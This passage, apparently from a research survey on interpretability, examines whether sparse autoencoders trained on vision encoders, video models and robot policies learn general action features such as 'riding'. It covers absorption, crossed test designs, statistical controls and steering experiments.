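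In real pictures, a ridden horse also has a colour, a background and a rider wearing particular clothes, and no autoencoder has enough features to give every combination its own. Training should therefore favour narrow features most strongly for combinations that are both common and fairly uniform, such as horse riding.

### Splitting, absorption and composition

Researchers distinguish several ways an autoencoder can fail to keep a concept in one feature. In splitting, horse riding, cycling and camel riding each get their own feature, and no feature covers all of them. In absorption, a general riding feature exists but is inactive where a narrower feature represents the riding instead. It might be active for people on camels and elephants but not for people on horses, because a "horse riding" feature already represents those. In composition, things that often occur together, such as a horse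 and its rider, merge into one feature.

A feature that responds only to people on horses could result from any of these, so a researcher has to look at what else the autoencoder has learned. Absorption is especially easy to miss because the obvious first test for a riding feature is a photograph of someone on a horse, and an absorbed feature would not respond to it. Its top images might all show camels and elephants, and an explainer could reasonably call it "exotic animals".

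In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an encoder's information about a class is captured by a single feature. They trained autoencoders on DINOv2's patch vectors for ADE20K, a dataset of images in which people have labelled the regions. For each class, they divided the F1 score (which combines missed detections and false alarms) of the best single feature by that of a linear classifier trained on the encoder's vectors. For an ordinary TopK autoencoder, this ratio averaged 57.5%, so the best single feature was much worse than the classifier at detecting even ordinary objects and surfaces. There is no obvious reason why a single feature would do better at detecting riding.

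They give two reasons for this. First, when the number of active features is fixed, features that mix several concepts can give the best reconstruction, so pieces of a concept may be more useful to the autoencoder than the whole. Second, training treats each patch separately. The total loss is a sum over patches, so shuffling the patches of every image wouldn't change it. The loss therefore doesn't reward covering a whole lawn with one feature rather than with several that each cover scattered bits of grass.

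Spatial-SAE divides the features into two groups. One group describes what a patch shares with its neighbours, and training penalises differences between neighbouring patches. The other describes local detail. With TopK, Spatial-SAE raised the relative F1 score from 57.5% to 65.4%. Region coherence, which measures whether patches in the same labelled region have more similar features than equally distant patches in different regions, rose from 15.5 to 25.9. On synthetic data with known concepts, Spatial-SAE recovered them better in 288 of 300 settings.

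The improvement came with worse reconstruction. The share of variance explained fell by 0.11 for the coarsest patterns in the image and by 0.37 for the finest. This could matter for riding, because the contact between a leg and a saddle is a fine detail. The method encourages one feature to cover a whole horse, but it doesn't encourage horse riding and cycling to share a feature. Autoencoders trained to be consistent over time in video have the same limitation.

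### Do general features survive alongside narrow ones?

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) looked for general features with narrower ones beneath them. They trained six types of autoencoder, each with about 6,144 features, on part of a collection of three million captioned web images, and used other parts to build and evaluate the hierarchies. For most types, they linked a narrow feature to a general one if the general feature was active in at least 90% of the cases where the narrow one was, giving more weight to strong activations.

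For CLIP, an ordinary TopK autoencoder had 2,120 features in such a hierarchy, about a third of its total. Of these, 225 were general features, with an average of 13 narrower ones each. For DINOv2, the hierarchy had only 833 features, of which 124 were general. An autoencoder can evidently keep a general feature alongside narrow ones, which makes a general feature for riding more plausible.

Grandien and colleagues mostly show examples of things. In one, birds include chickens, which include roosters, hens and eggs. Another is a feature for "pool" that covers swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables. This feature probably comes from CLIP's captions, since billiard tables and swimming pools have little in common except the word. If CLIP groups such different-looking scenes because they share a noun, it might also group horses and bicycles because their captions share a verb.

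But the general features were often inconsistent. Grandien and colleagues describe a soft form of absorption, in which the general feature stays active but weakens as the narrow one gets stronger. A riding feature affected by this might activate at 5 on a camel and only 1 on a horse. The average relation between general and narrow activations was positive for every type of autoencoder with a usable hierarchy, but each type also had many groups in which it was negative.

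Complete absorption is harder to count with this method. A riding feature that didn't fire on horses would fail the 90% rule and have no link to "horse riding", so it would be missing from the hierarchy. We can't tell how many of the other 4,000 or so features in the TopK autoencoder are completely absorbed in this way and how many have no related narrower features.

One of the six types did better. It is trained to rebuild each vector from the same set of features at several levels of sparsity, from 64 active features up to all 6,144. For CLIP, its hierarchy contained 3,341 features, 1,372 of them general, and the narrow features were active alongside the general ones more often. However, about 1,700 of its features overlapped heavily with a neighbour and may be near-duplicates. Another type imposed a fixed hierarchy of 361 general features with 16 narrow ones each. Its general features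 were fairly coherent, but many of the narrow ones had no clear meaning, so reserving a place for general features does not seem to be enough.

The pattern was similar for CLIP, DINOv2 and the language model Gemma 4, which also processes images. Grandien and colleagues therefore blame how the autoencoders are trained more than the encoders, as long as the encoder's vectors contain enough information. They suggest that an autoencoder with more active features and more consistent general features could be more useful than a sparser one.

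One could use their method to search for actions, starting with features labelled "horse riding" and "cycling" and checking whether they share a general feature. Unlike Olson and colleagues' test, the method doesn't need a tree of nouns, so it would not penalise a riding feature for including both animals and machines.

### Features with several dimensions

The interpretability company Goodfire has proposed a different kind of feature. In *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), each feature is a block of several directions instead of one. The reconstruction becomes

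x̂ = z_1 D_1 + z_2 D_2 + … + z_G D_G

where each z_g is a short list of numbers and D_g is a set of directions. In two of the three versions, training keeps the k blocks for which z_g is longest and sets the rest to zero. The length of z_g measures how strongly the concept is present, and its direction shows which variant of the concept it is.

The activation vector of a riding block could therefore be long whenever anyone is riding and point in different directions for horses, bicycles and camels. The block would count as one active feature, so the autoencoder would not lower that count by replacing it with narrower features. Blocks also take less information to specify. Choosing one of four blocks, each with three directions, takes 2 bits, while choosing any three of the same twelve directions takes about 7.8.

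On synthetic data made by adding up known shapes, blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape, compared with about 53% for an ordinary TopK autoencoder. In DINOv3, blocks that were allowed 16 dimensions used about three on average. Fel and colleagues also examined the curve detectors of InceptionV1, each of which responds to curves at a narrow range of angles. Ordinary autoencoder features divide the angles in the same way, but a single block covered all 360 degrees. They conclude that the many separate features come from the autoencoder, not the network. This is a clear case of splitting, though for a much simpler concept than riding.

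Their lighting experiment is more relevant to actions, because it tests a property across different objects. They made computer models of twelve objects, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot, and moved a simulated sun around each one. They then searched for DINOv3 blocks that changed with the light in the same way across the whole series. One block followed the amount of sunlight and another the amount of shadow, and both were active for all twelve objects.

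DINOv3 can therefore represent a property separately from the object that has it, and a block can capture that property. Riding is probably harder to separate, because a cyclist and a person on an elephant look quite different, while sunlight brightens a cow and a teapot in much the same way. But the same search could be repeated with pictures in which the action changes and the object stays the same.

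*Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, a post by Fel, Kowal and Byun about the same research, shows a block that seems to represent parts of hands holding an object. The position within the block runs from the wrist to the fingertips. This suggests that the block represents hands, since a block for holding might instead vary with the grip or the object held. Checking whether the block also activates on a picture of an empty hand would help to decide between the two.

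Blocks don't guarantee a general riding feature either. The training rule allows a horse block to have one direction for being ridden and a bicycle block to have another, so riding could still be divided by mount.

### What a failed search would show

If no feature in an autoencoder responds to riding across several mounts, that shows only that this autoencoder, with its particular size, sparsity and training images, does not keep riding in one feature. The image encoder could still represent riding in general. The information might be spread over several features or left in the reconstruction error, x − x̂.

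A linear classifier could help separate these possibilities. One could train it to distinguish ridden horses and bicycles from riderless ones, then test it on camels and elephants. The encoder's vectors x and the autoencoder's reconstructions x̂ should each have their own classifier.

| Result on camels and elephants | Likely explanation for the missing feature |
|---|---|
| Works with x and with x̂ | The autoencoder has spread riding over several features |
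| Works with x but not with x̂ | The autoencoder has lost the information |
| Fails with x, but separate classifiers for each mount work | The encoder represents riding differently for each mount |
| Fails with x, and so do the separate classifiers | This layer has no riding information that a linear classifier can find |

The missing feature would reflect something about the encoder only in the last two cases, and even then the result would apply to only one layer. A classifier that succeeded with x would need a further check, because it might have learned to recognise a straddling posture.

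Finding an action feature would be more informative than failing to find one. If a single feature responded to riding on mounts not used to select it, but not to the same mounts without riders or to people straddling fences, that would be good evidence that the encoder separates the action from the object and that the autoencoder keeps the action in one feature.

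## How can an action feature be told apart from an object feature?

Telling a general riding feature from a feature for horses, or for riding horses, requires a set of pictures with a crossed design, in which every action appears with several objects and every object appears with and without the action.

### Riding, crossed with three mounts

HICO-DET, the dataset on which Pruss and colleagues tested BLIP-2, is the closest thing to a ready-made set, with 37,633 training images and 9,546 test images. *Learning to Detect Human-Object Interactions* (2017), which introduced it, explains why each object needs several actions. In an older dataset, Stanford 40 Actions, the only category involving a car was "repairing a car", so a program could identify the action just by recognising the car.

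HICO-DET has 117 actions and 80 kinds of object, but only 600 of the 9,360 possible combinations. Most of the others make no sense, such as riding a toaster, and *Classifying All Interacting Pairs in a Single Shot* (2020) notes that the dataset covers only combinations considered relevant. Riding is among the better-covered actions, so one can compare horses, bicycles and elephants with and without riders.

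Suppose a search has produced three candidate features. For each mount, we record the share of ridden and unridden pictures on which the feature is active, and subtract:

d(mount) = share of ridden pictures − share of unridden pictures

Here are some invented results.

| Feature | Horse (ridden / unridden) | Bicycle (ridden / unridden) | Elephant (ridden / unridden) | Mean difference | Smallest difference |
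|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.05 / 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.85 / 0.06 | 0.80 / 0.05 | 0.70 / 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.05 / 0.02 | 0.10 / 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

Feature A is an object feature, because it responds to horses and a rider makes almost no difference. Feature C is an object-specific action feature, because it responds to people riding horses and to little else. Only feature B responds to riding on all three mounts, which makes it a general action feature. Nearly all of C's mean difference of 0.30 comes from horses, so the mean could be mistaken for a moderate response to riding in general. Checking the smallest difference avoids this mistake.

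We have to compare ridden and unridden pictures separately for each mount. Suppose 90% of the ridden pictures show horses, 8% bicycles and 2% elephants, while 80% of the unridden ones show bicycles, 10% horses and 10% elephants. If we compared all the ridden pictures with all the unridden ones, the difference would be 0.71 for A, 0.79 for B and 0.79 for C. All three would look like riding features, including the one that only detects horses.

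Judging a feature by its smallest difference is a strict test. For example, absorption could leave a riding feature with a large difference for bicycles and elephants but almost none for horses, and the test would reject it. It therefore makes sense to report every difference, and to check the scores from before the TopK step when a feature is unexpectedly inactive.

### Missing labels

It is harder to establish that an object is not being ridden than that it is. HICO-DET grew out of an earlier dataset, HICO, whose labels apply to whole images. In *HICO*, Chao, Wang and colleagues (2015) aimed to label every interaction with a given kind of object in each image. For bicycles, they first asked whether the image showed a person, a bicycle and any interaction between them. If it did, they asked about specific actions, such as riding, walking, hopping on or repairing the bicycle.

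The resulting labels are still incomplete. Noack, Lei and colleagues (2026) point out in *SHOE* that a picture of someone on a motorcycle may be labelled "race" but not "ride" or "straddle", though these are equally true. A missing "ride" label therefore doesn't show that nobody is riding.

Even a few such labeling errors could account for all of feature B's apparent false alarms on horses. If 7% of the horses labeled unridden actually had riders, a feature that was active on 85% of ridden horses and nothing else would appear to be active on 6% of unridden ones, which is feature B's figure in the table. A researcher could reduce the problem by counting racing and straddling a mount as riding, and by checking the remaining unridden pictures by hand.

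### Bystanders, posture and setting

Feature B could still represent something that accompanies riding on all three mounts, most simply a person close to a large object. HICO-DET can test this, because 80 of its 600 combinations are "non-interaction" categories, according to *Transferable Interactiveness Knowledge for Human-Object Interaction Detection* (2021). These include pictures of a person near a horse but not doing anything with it. Pictures of people feeding horses or walking bicycles are a harder test, because the person is also touching or attending to the mount.

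Testing whether a feature responds to posture rather than riding requires pictures from outside the riding categories. HICO-DET includes people sitting on couches, but pictures of people straddling fences or fallen logs would probably have to come from elsewhere. If feature B were active on 60% of the people straddling fences, "straddling" would be a better name for it than "riding", however well it detected riding on the three mounts.

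Equipment is an easy confound to overlook. Many cyclists and horse riders wear helmets, so a helmet feature could be mistaken for a riding feature in a test that used only bicycles and horses. A helmet feature would activate on a helmeted person standing beside a bicycle but not on a bareheaded person riding an elephant, so either image would reveal the mistake.

The setting and the size of the mount in the picture also need to match. HICO-DET has boxes around the people and objects in more than 150,000 pairs, so a program could match each ridden horse with an unridden one that fills a similar share of the frame. Matching the background is harder. One could sort the pictures into fields, roads, beaches and arenas and compare only within each group, but some groups would be nearly empty, since datasets like this have few pictures of people riding elephants on roads. Another option is to edit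 the pictures, which Klotz and colleagues have tried for other concepts.

### Searching thousands of features without being fooled by luck

The autoencoder that Stevens and colleagues trained on CLIP has 24,576 features. If a test passes one useless feature in a thousand, about 25 useless features will pass. Dividing the usual 5% error rate by the number of features gives a significance threshold of about 0.000002 for each one, and a small set of elephant pictures may not be enough to meet it.

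A better approach is to select features using some mounts, such as horses and bicycles, and test them on others, such as elephants and motorcycles. If 25 features had passed the first stage by luck, the chance that any of them would pass a second one-in-a-thousand test is about 2.5%. New mounts also help with confounds, while new photographs of the same mounts would not. The helmet feature could easily pass on motorcycles, so the test mounts should include some whose riders lack the usual equipment.

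Olson and colleagues ran a similar test that varied the style of a picture. They trained classifiers on autoencoder features from ordinary ImageNet photographs, then tested them on pencil sketches and artistic renditions of the same classes. A test for riding would vary the mount instead of the style.

To measure how high a feature can score by luck, one can also shuffle the ridden and unridden labels among the pictures of each mount, repeat the entire search and record the best score. After a thousand shuffles, a genuine candidate should beat almost all of the recorded scores. This doesn't rule out a confound, because a confound is a real pattern in the pictures, and shuffling the labels removes its correlation with them too.

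Some combinations have too few pictures for these tests. Pruss and colleagues counted fewer than ten training examples for 138 of the 600. With 20 ridden and 20 unridden elephants, feature B's difference of 0.62 would have a margin of error of about 0.23 either way, which would be enough to show that B responds to elephant riding. For feature C, whose difference on elephants is 0.07, the margin would be about 0.15, so we couldn't tell a weak response from none.

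### Matching groups of features to labels

The nearest existing method comes from Klotz and colleagues, who test whether autoencoder features correspond to concepts that people have labelled. They used bird photographs labelled for 312 attributes, and COCO, which shows everyday scenes with the same 80 kinds of object as HICO-DET. They trained autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 features on the class token from the last layer of CLIP and DINOv2.

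The method first looks for features whose activity matches a label. Let P be the share of a feature's active images that have the label, and R the share of labelled images on which it is active. The match is

F_β = (1 + β²) P R / (β² P + R)

With β = 1, P and R count equally. Klotz and colleagues got their best matches with β = 0.5, which gives more weight to P. Suppose half of the riding pictures in a dataset show horses. A feature that is active on exactly those pictures has P = 1 and R = 0.5, while a vague "people outdoors" feature might have P = 0.5 and R = 1. Both score 0.67 with β = 1. With β = 0.5, the horse-riding feature scores 0.83 and the vague one 0.56.

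The method then sets aside the labelled images that the first feature covers and looks for the feature that best matches the rest. Together the features form a group, which counts as active when any of them is active. The search stops after three features, or earlier if another feature would not improve the match. In the riding example, adding a cycling feature and an elephant-riding feature could raise the score from 0.67 to 1.

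These groups consistently matched the labels better than single features. When Klotz and colleagues raised the limit to 20 features, half of the bird attributes needed no more than five. Groups are useful when an autoencoder has split a concept, but testing them addresses a slightly different question from the one about features A, B and C. A perfect score for "horse riding", "cycling" and "elephant riding" together would show that the autoencoder represents riding through several narrower features. A researcher looking for one general feature should also report the score of the best single feature.

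With more features, a good match is more likely to occur by accident. To correct for this, Klotz and colleagues ran the same matching on an autoencoder with random weights and subtracted its score, which rose steadily with the number of features for both encoders and both datasets. A search for actions could use the same correction. It measures how well random combinations of the encoder's real information can match a label, whereas shuffling the labels measures only what luck can produce.

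A feature can match a label well without representing what the label names. One feature matched the COCO label "sports ball", and its top four images were all related to tennis, but only two clearly contained a ball. The feature may respond to tennis scenes rather than balls. This would reverse the usual worry about action labels, because an object label would have been matched to a feature for an activity or its setting.

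### Changing one thing in the picture

To test whether the matched features respond to the concept itself, Klotz and colleagues used the image generator Flux2 to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. In 2,933 pairs, one attribute of a bird changes, such as its breast going from plain to spotted. In another 2,534, every instance of one kind of object disappears from a COCO scene. They only removed objects, because adding a car to a scene that had contained a table would often look absurd.

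For each pair, they compare the matched group before and after the edit:

δ = (1 if the group is active after, otherwise 0) − (1 if it was active before, otherwise 0)

The perturbation score is the average δ for attributes the edits add, minus the average δ for those they remove. If a "spotted breast" group were active on 10% of the birds before they gained spots and on 70% afterwards, the first average would be 0.6. For the COCO pairs, only removal counts, so the highest possible score is 1.

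Untrained autoencoders and random activations scored near zero on both sets of pairs, and trained autoencoders scored well above that. The monosemanticity score barely differed among the three. This is a strong argument for testing features with edited pictures, since a measure that gives an untrained autoencoder a nearly perfect score is of little use for evaluating a trained one.

On COCO with CLIP, autoencoders with more features matched the labels better, with little further gain beyond 512 to 1,024 features. The perturbation score also rose at first but then, less expectedly, fell for three of the four types of autoencoder. The fourth, Matryoshka, kept improving up to 2,048 features but scored lower overall. On the bird pictures, ordinary TopK autoencoders matched labels best at 2,048 features, but their perturbation score peaked with far fewer features and then dropped sharply. With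 DINOv2, the decline was mostly milder.

Larger autoencoders can therefore contain features that fit a label better but respond less well when the labelled thing changes. One plausible reason is that some features follow the context in which a concept appears. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes, but their largest autoencoder had 4,096 features, while the collections people might search for a riding feature have 65,536 or more. Whether the decline continues at that scale is unknown, so a good match to the labels is not enough reason to trust a riding feature from such a collection.

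The score is somewhat noisy. Groups matched to attributes that the edit was not meant to change still switched on or off in 21% of cases on the bird pairs and 12% on COCO. Some of this may come from the editing, which can alter more than it should.

### What pairs for actions would need

Klotz and colleagues vary objects and bird attributes but not actions, and their method of removing things from images can't isolate riding. Erasing the rider from a horse removes a person as well as an action, so a feature for people would respond to the edit just as a riding feature should. A better edit would move the rider to the ground beside the horse and keep the same person, horse and background.

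This edit also changes the person's posture, so a second edit could seat the person astride a fence next to the horse. A third might move a bystander from one side of the horse to the other, which should not affect a riding feature. If its activity changed anyway, the feature would probably be responding to traces of the editing.

The same edits would have to work for several mounts, each scored separately, so that a feature for horse riding could not pass on its horse results alone. The COCO set has about 32 pairs for each kind of object. That many pairs per mount would be enough to estimate a response rate of 70% to within about 16 percentage points, which is probably precise enough to separate features like B and C.

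Making the pairs would be laborious. An automatic check approved 2,504 of the COCO removals, but Klotz and colleagues then rejected 903 (36%) by hand, mostly because part of the object was still there. Moving a rider off an elephant is surely harder than erasing an umbrella. Photographs of the same person on and beside the same horse or bicycle would avoid the need for editing and would be easy to take.

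The layout also works for other actions. HICO-DET has images of people eating apples and people cutting apples, so one could cross eating with several foods. Running needs no object, so one could instead vary who runs, using images of dogs, horses and people both running and standing still.

### What steering adds

The crossed test measures what activates a feature, whereas steering measures what the feature does to the model's output.

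The clearest examples come from Stevens and colleagues, who suppressed features for blue feathers and sand. They suppressed the sand feature in every patch of the picture, not only the sandy ones, and the labels outside the sandy areas hardly changed. This makes it unlikely that the intervention simply damaged the model's output. But these are individual demonstrations. They acknowledge that finding features that can be manipulated still takes manual exploration, and they don't report how often suppression works.

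For riding, a useful control would be to suppress a different feature that is equally active on the same picture of someone riding a horse. If that weakened "riding" just as much, the effect would not be specific to the riding feature.

Ferrando and colleagues steered features on a blank white image, which avoids another problem because the image contains no horse or racecourse that could affect the interpretation. In one case, the top images led to the description "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering gave a dense cluster of thin branches with berries. If the feature does represent branches, the verb "perched" described something else in the top images.

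Descriptions from steering alone were less accurate overall. When Ferrando and colleagues tested the descriptions by generating pictures from them, Gemma 3 scored 68% with steering and 79% with top images and heatmaps. Combining steering with the top images raised the score to 84%. Replacing the feature's direction with a random one of the same length made the results much worse, so the descriptions depend on the feature.

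Ferrando and colleagues grouped about 5,000 well-described features by meaning, and one of the 30 groups was "Human poses/figures". That group would be a sensible place to look for riding, though its name suggests that riding may be hard to separate from posture. An empty picture wouldn't settle the matter, because features B and C might both make the language model report a person riding a horse. Horses are what people most often ride in captions.

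Steering many features has no visible effect, so a riding feature that does nothing when steered may still represent riding. Zhang and colleagues steered 100 features labelled as objects in LLaVA's language model, and only 11 changed its answer. The researchers suggest that other features may suppress the effect, and note that results depend heavily on the prompt. The rate could also differ for a vision encoder.

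The effect of amplifying a feature can be just as hard to interpret. LLaVA wrongly answered that a map showed Bolivia covering part of the Amazon Basin. When Zhang and colleagues amplified a feature for the word "Barcelona" on street signs, the model began to describe what the map actually showed, even though the question had nothing to do with Barcelona. They attribute this to the feature increasing the model's attention to writing in the image, which would be hard to guess from its label.

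Steering could therefore make feature C look like feature B. C is active only when someone rides a horse, but the direction it adds may contain something common to all riding. Amplifying it on a picture of a parked bicycle might produce a caption about cycling, even though C is almost never active on real cyclists. The generated pictures in Daujotas's project have the same limitation. Suppressing C on a photograph of a cyclist would usually do nothing because there is no activation to remove, but the crossed test would already have shown that C is usually inactive on cyclists.

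It makes sense to run the crossed test first and then steer the features that pass. If suppressing feature B weakened the model's "riding" prediction for horses, bicycles and elephants alike, that would be evidence that the feature both activates on riding and helps the model identify it.

### Has anyone run the crossed test?

No published study seems to cross actions with objects for autoencoder features of still images. Research on these features is growing quickly, so one may have gone unnoticed, but the main evaluations use objects, scenes or attributes.

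*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, the paper on construction hazards, comes closest in design. It trains autoencoders on five parts of a vision-language model, including layer 27 of the vision encoder. It ranks the autoencoders' features for the worker, the excavator and the relation between them on one set of images, then evaluates them on another, which guards against features that rank highly by chance.

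But the design has only one kind of machine, so a feature that separated pictures with the relation from pictures without it could be specific to excavators, just as feature C is specific to horses. Adding cranes and forklifts, each shown with a worker in danger in some pictures and at a safe distance in others, would make the design a crossed test of the relation. The relation is also closer to a spatial arrangement than to an action like riding.

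## Do models of video and robot control have features for actions?

A photograph of a hand holding a cup just above a table could show someone picking the cup up or putting it down. A video shows which way the cup moves. Video models and robot policies (networks that turn camera images into a robot's movements) therefore have evidence about actions that a still-image encoder lacks. The strongest candidates for general action features come from robot policies, but even these may represent something simpler, such as the position of the robot's gripper.

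### Clips with the object left blank

The dataset Something-Something v2 contains about 220,000 short clips of people handling objects. Each clip has one of 174 labels that name an action without specifying the object, such as "pushing [something] from left to right". The object therefore varies within each label, as a crossed design requires, but the labels don't ensure that each object also appears with other actions.

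*Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Dokme and Vishwanath, 2026) trained autoencoders on these clips using two encoders. VideoMAE learns by filling in hidden parts of videos, so it can detect changes between frames. DINOv2 processes each of a clip's 16 frames separately. Each autoencoder had 6,144 features, with 64 active on each patch, and learned from 10,000 clips.

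A feature's action purity measures whether it follows an action. It is the share of the eight clips that activate the feature most that have the most common label among the eight. For a standard autoencoder on DINOv2, the top 50 features averaged 1.36 clips out of 8, and the best feature reached 3. Adding a training term that rewards similar activations on the same patch in consecutive frames raised the average to 1.60. Rewarding similar activations on neighbouring patches raised it to 1.74, and the best feature reached 4.

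These scores are low, so most of these features evidently don't follow any single label. The minimum score is 1, which means all eight clips have different labels. Eight clips drawn at random would average about 1.15 if all labels were equally common, and more if they were not.

Action purity can also underrate a general action feature. Pushing something off a table and pushing it from left to right have different labels, so a feature that responded perfectly to all pushing could still score badly. A feature for bottles could score well on a pouring label if most of the pouring clips showed bottles. Counting the different objects in the top clips would help distinguish action features from object features.

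The clearest example is a DINOv2 feature that responds to clips labelled "pushing [something] off the table". It activates mostly on the pushing hand. DINOv2 processes one frame at a time, so the feature must respond to something visible in a single frame, perhaps the arrangement of a flat hand beside an object at the edge of a table, rather than to movement. The camera angle could also contribute if people tended to film this action with the table's edge in view. Clips of a hand resting at the edge, or of someone pushing a cup off with a stick, would show what activates the feature.

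An even simpler test would be to play a clip backwards, which makes picking up a cup look much like putting it down. DINOv2 produces the same activations for each frame in either direction, so a feature's average and maximum over the clip can't change. No DINOv2 feature can distinguish picking up from putting down unless the frames themselves differ, for example in how the fingers are placed. A VideoMAE feature could make the distinction, but Dokme and Vishwanath don't report this test.

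### Classifying actions from the features

Dokme and Vishwanath also trained linear classifiers to predict a clip's label. The classifier was right 17.4% of the time using DINOv2's own vectors, compared with about 0.6% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 19.1% with a standard autoencoder's features and to 21.3% with those from the best of the versions trained for consistency.

This gain is weak evidence that individual features represent actions, because the classifier also had more numbers to combine as evidence, 6,144 instead of 768. In a control, Dokme and Vishwanath fixed the autoencoder's feature directions at random values and trained only its encoder. The classifier did about as well, at 19.6% against 19.7% with learned directions. Learning the directions apparently didn't help it recognise actions, although it made the autoencoder much better at reconstructing DINOv2's vectors.

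VideoMAE's vectors gave 29.2% before any autoencoder and 32.4% after. Its large lead over DINOv2 would be expected if motion helps. But VideoMAE had also trained on this kind of clip, in Something-Something v2, which may explain some of the lead.

Dokme and Vishwanath set to zero the ten features with the largest weights in the classifier. In the autoencoder trained for consistency between frames, this lowered accuracy by 9.3 points, from 20.2% to 10.9%, whereas removing ten random features did not lower it. In the standard autoencoder, removing the top ten lowered accuracy by only 1.0 point. They conclude that training for consistency concentrates the predictive information in a few features.

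However, removing the top 100 features from the same autoencoder left accuracy at 16.1%, a smaller drop than removing only ten. The 9.3-point drop therefore can't simply measure how much information about actions the ten features contain. Part of it probably comes from upsetting the balance between the classifier's positive and negative weights, since Dokme and Vishwanath did not retrain the classifier after removing the features. The ten features could also represent hands or tables, which help predict many of these labels.

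### Features that flicker

Features in video should ideally stay active as long as the thing they represent is present. Dokme and Vishwanath measured this by correlating each feature's activation in one frame with its activation in the next. The average correlation was 0.435 for DINOv2's original coordinates and 0.277, or 36% lower, for the standard autoencoder's features.

They attribute this to the TopK rule, which keeps only the 64 highest-scoring features on each patch and sets the rest to zero. If a feature ranks 64th in one frame and 65th in the next, its activation drops to zero although its score has barely changed. A feature for a pushing hand might therefore be active in frame 3, inactive in frame 4 and active again in frame 6, even if the hand pushes throughout.

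Averaging the activations over time afterwards barely improved the correlation and reduced the classifier's accuracy from 19.1% to 7.1%. Training for consistency worked better, and one version reached a correlation of 0.462 with 20.0% accuracy.

But training features to be consistent between frames may favour objects over actions, because a table is there for the whole clip while a push starts and stops. At a middle layer of DINOv2, this training reduced the classifier's accuracy from 11.3% to 2.4%.

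VideoMAE's features scored much higher than DINOv2's on monosemanticity, but this is no reason to think that they represent actions more cleanly. VideoMAE's scored about 0.97 and DINOv2's between 0.32 and 0.37 when the similarity between clips was measured with each model's own vectors. When Dokme and Vishwanath used CLIP's vectors for both, every autoencoder scored about 0.68. VideoMAE may place most clips close together, which would make any group of clips look alike.

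### Recognising the verb without the hand

The pushing feature activated on the hand, but an action is also visible in what happens to the object. In *Do Egocentric Video-Language Models Capture Both Hand- and Object-Centric Cues?*, Tateno, Stergiou and colleagues (2026) separated these two cues by using software to paint out either the hands or the handled object in first-person cooking videos. They asked 18 people to choose the right verb from ten options. They gave the same task to LaViLa and Helping Hands, two models trained only on first-person video, and to their own model, which they had trained to use both cues.

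| Share of verbs correct | Original clip | Hands removed | Object removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73.6% | 70.5% | 63.9% |
| LaViLa | 52.1% | 34.4% | 43.8% |
| Helping Hands | 55.2% | 38.5% | 49.0% |
| Tateno and colleagues' model | 56.2% | 44.8% | 53.1% |

People identified the verb almost as well without seeing the hands. They had the object's name, but they could also watch the object move and change, as dough does when someone kneads it. The result therefore doesn't show that they could guess the verb from the kind of object alone. The name alone can't have helped much, because the nine wrong options were the verbs that most often go with that object. Measuring what the object's identity contributes would take another condition, with only the name or a still frame from before the action.

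The three models lost more accuracy without the hands than without the object. Tateno and colleagues found the opposite in models trained on more varied video. With all 97 verbs as options, LLaVA-Video-7B's accuracy fell from 26.9% to 24.3% without the hands and to 21.0% without the object. A feature labelled "stirring" could therefore respond to a hand in one model and to the contents of a pan in another. Running the edited clips through an autoencoder would show which, because a feature for stirring in general should respond when either the hands or the object is visible.

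### Grasping and carrying in robot policies

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) looks for action features in π0.5, a policy that receives camera images, a written instruction and the robot's own state. One part of the policy, PaliGemma, processes these inputs, and another, the action expert, generates the movements. The researchers averaged all the vectors in a layer at each moment, so their autoencoders show when a feature is active but not where in the image.

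The study covered two versions of π0.5, one fine-tuned on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and the other on DROID, a collection of recordings from real robots in many settings. In the LIBERO version, one PaliGemma feature activates when the gripper grasps an object and again when it puts the object down, so it activates twice in tasks with one object and four times in tasks with two. A second feature is active while the robot carries something, and a third while the gripper is above an object it is about to grasp. All three appeared in more than 99% of episodes, whatever the object or scene. The DROID version has a feature for pinching thin things such as plate edges, sugar packets and towels. It responds about half as strongly when the robot grips a can or a block.

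These are better candidates than any of the still-image features, mainly because of their timing. The same bowl is on the same table before, during and after a grasp, so a feature that turns on for the grasp and off afterwards can't simply represent bowls, tables or the room. But the gripper's position and the view from the robot's wrist camera change at the same moments. The grasping feature might represent a gripper close to a surface, which would explain why it is also active when the robot puts something down. Lowering the gripper beside an object and closing it on empty air would test this.

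Swann and colleagues describe another DROID feature as active when the robot grasps a lid, whether the lid is metal, glass, paper or plastic. It was active in 116 of the 135 episodes whose instructions mention a lid, and in 336 others, some of which involved opening a pot by its lid. In the episodes where it appears, it stays active for about 99% of the time, so it must usually be on before the robot has touched the lid. It may therefore represent lids, or the task of handling one, rather than the act of grasping one. Episodes in which a lid lies on the table while the robot does something else would help to tell which.

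Features that apply across many episodes are rare. Swann and colleagues labelled 30 features by hand as either general or memorised, meaning tied to particular episodes or scenes. They then trained a classifier to sort the rest by how often, how strongly and for how long they were active. In PaliGemma's layer 5, the classifier labelled 32 of 2,044 features as general in the LIBERO version and 104 of 2,046 in the DROID version. These counts are probably too low, since the classifier labelled the lid feature as memorised. The higher count for DROID, which has far more varied tasks, fits the idea that narrow training data produces narrow features.

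Steering showed that some of these features affect what the robot does. When Swann and colleagues added the direction of the feature for hovering before a grasp, the simulated robot moved above the object and stayed there without picking it up. When they added the carrying feature, the robot skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination, in one case pushing the basket out of the way. Both effects appeared in all three tasks they tried. But many other features with clear activity patterns had weak or unpredictable effects when steered.

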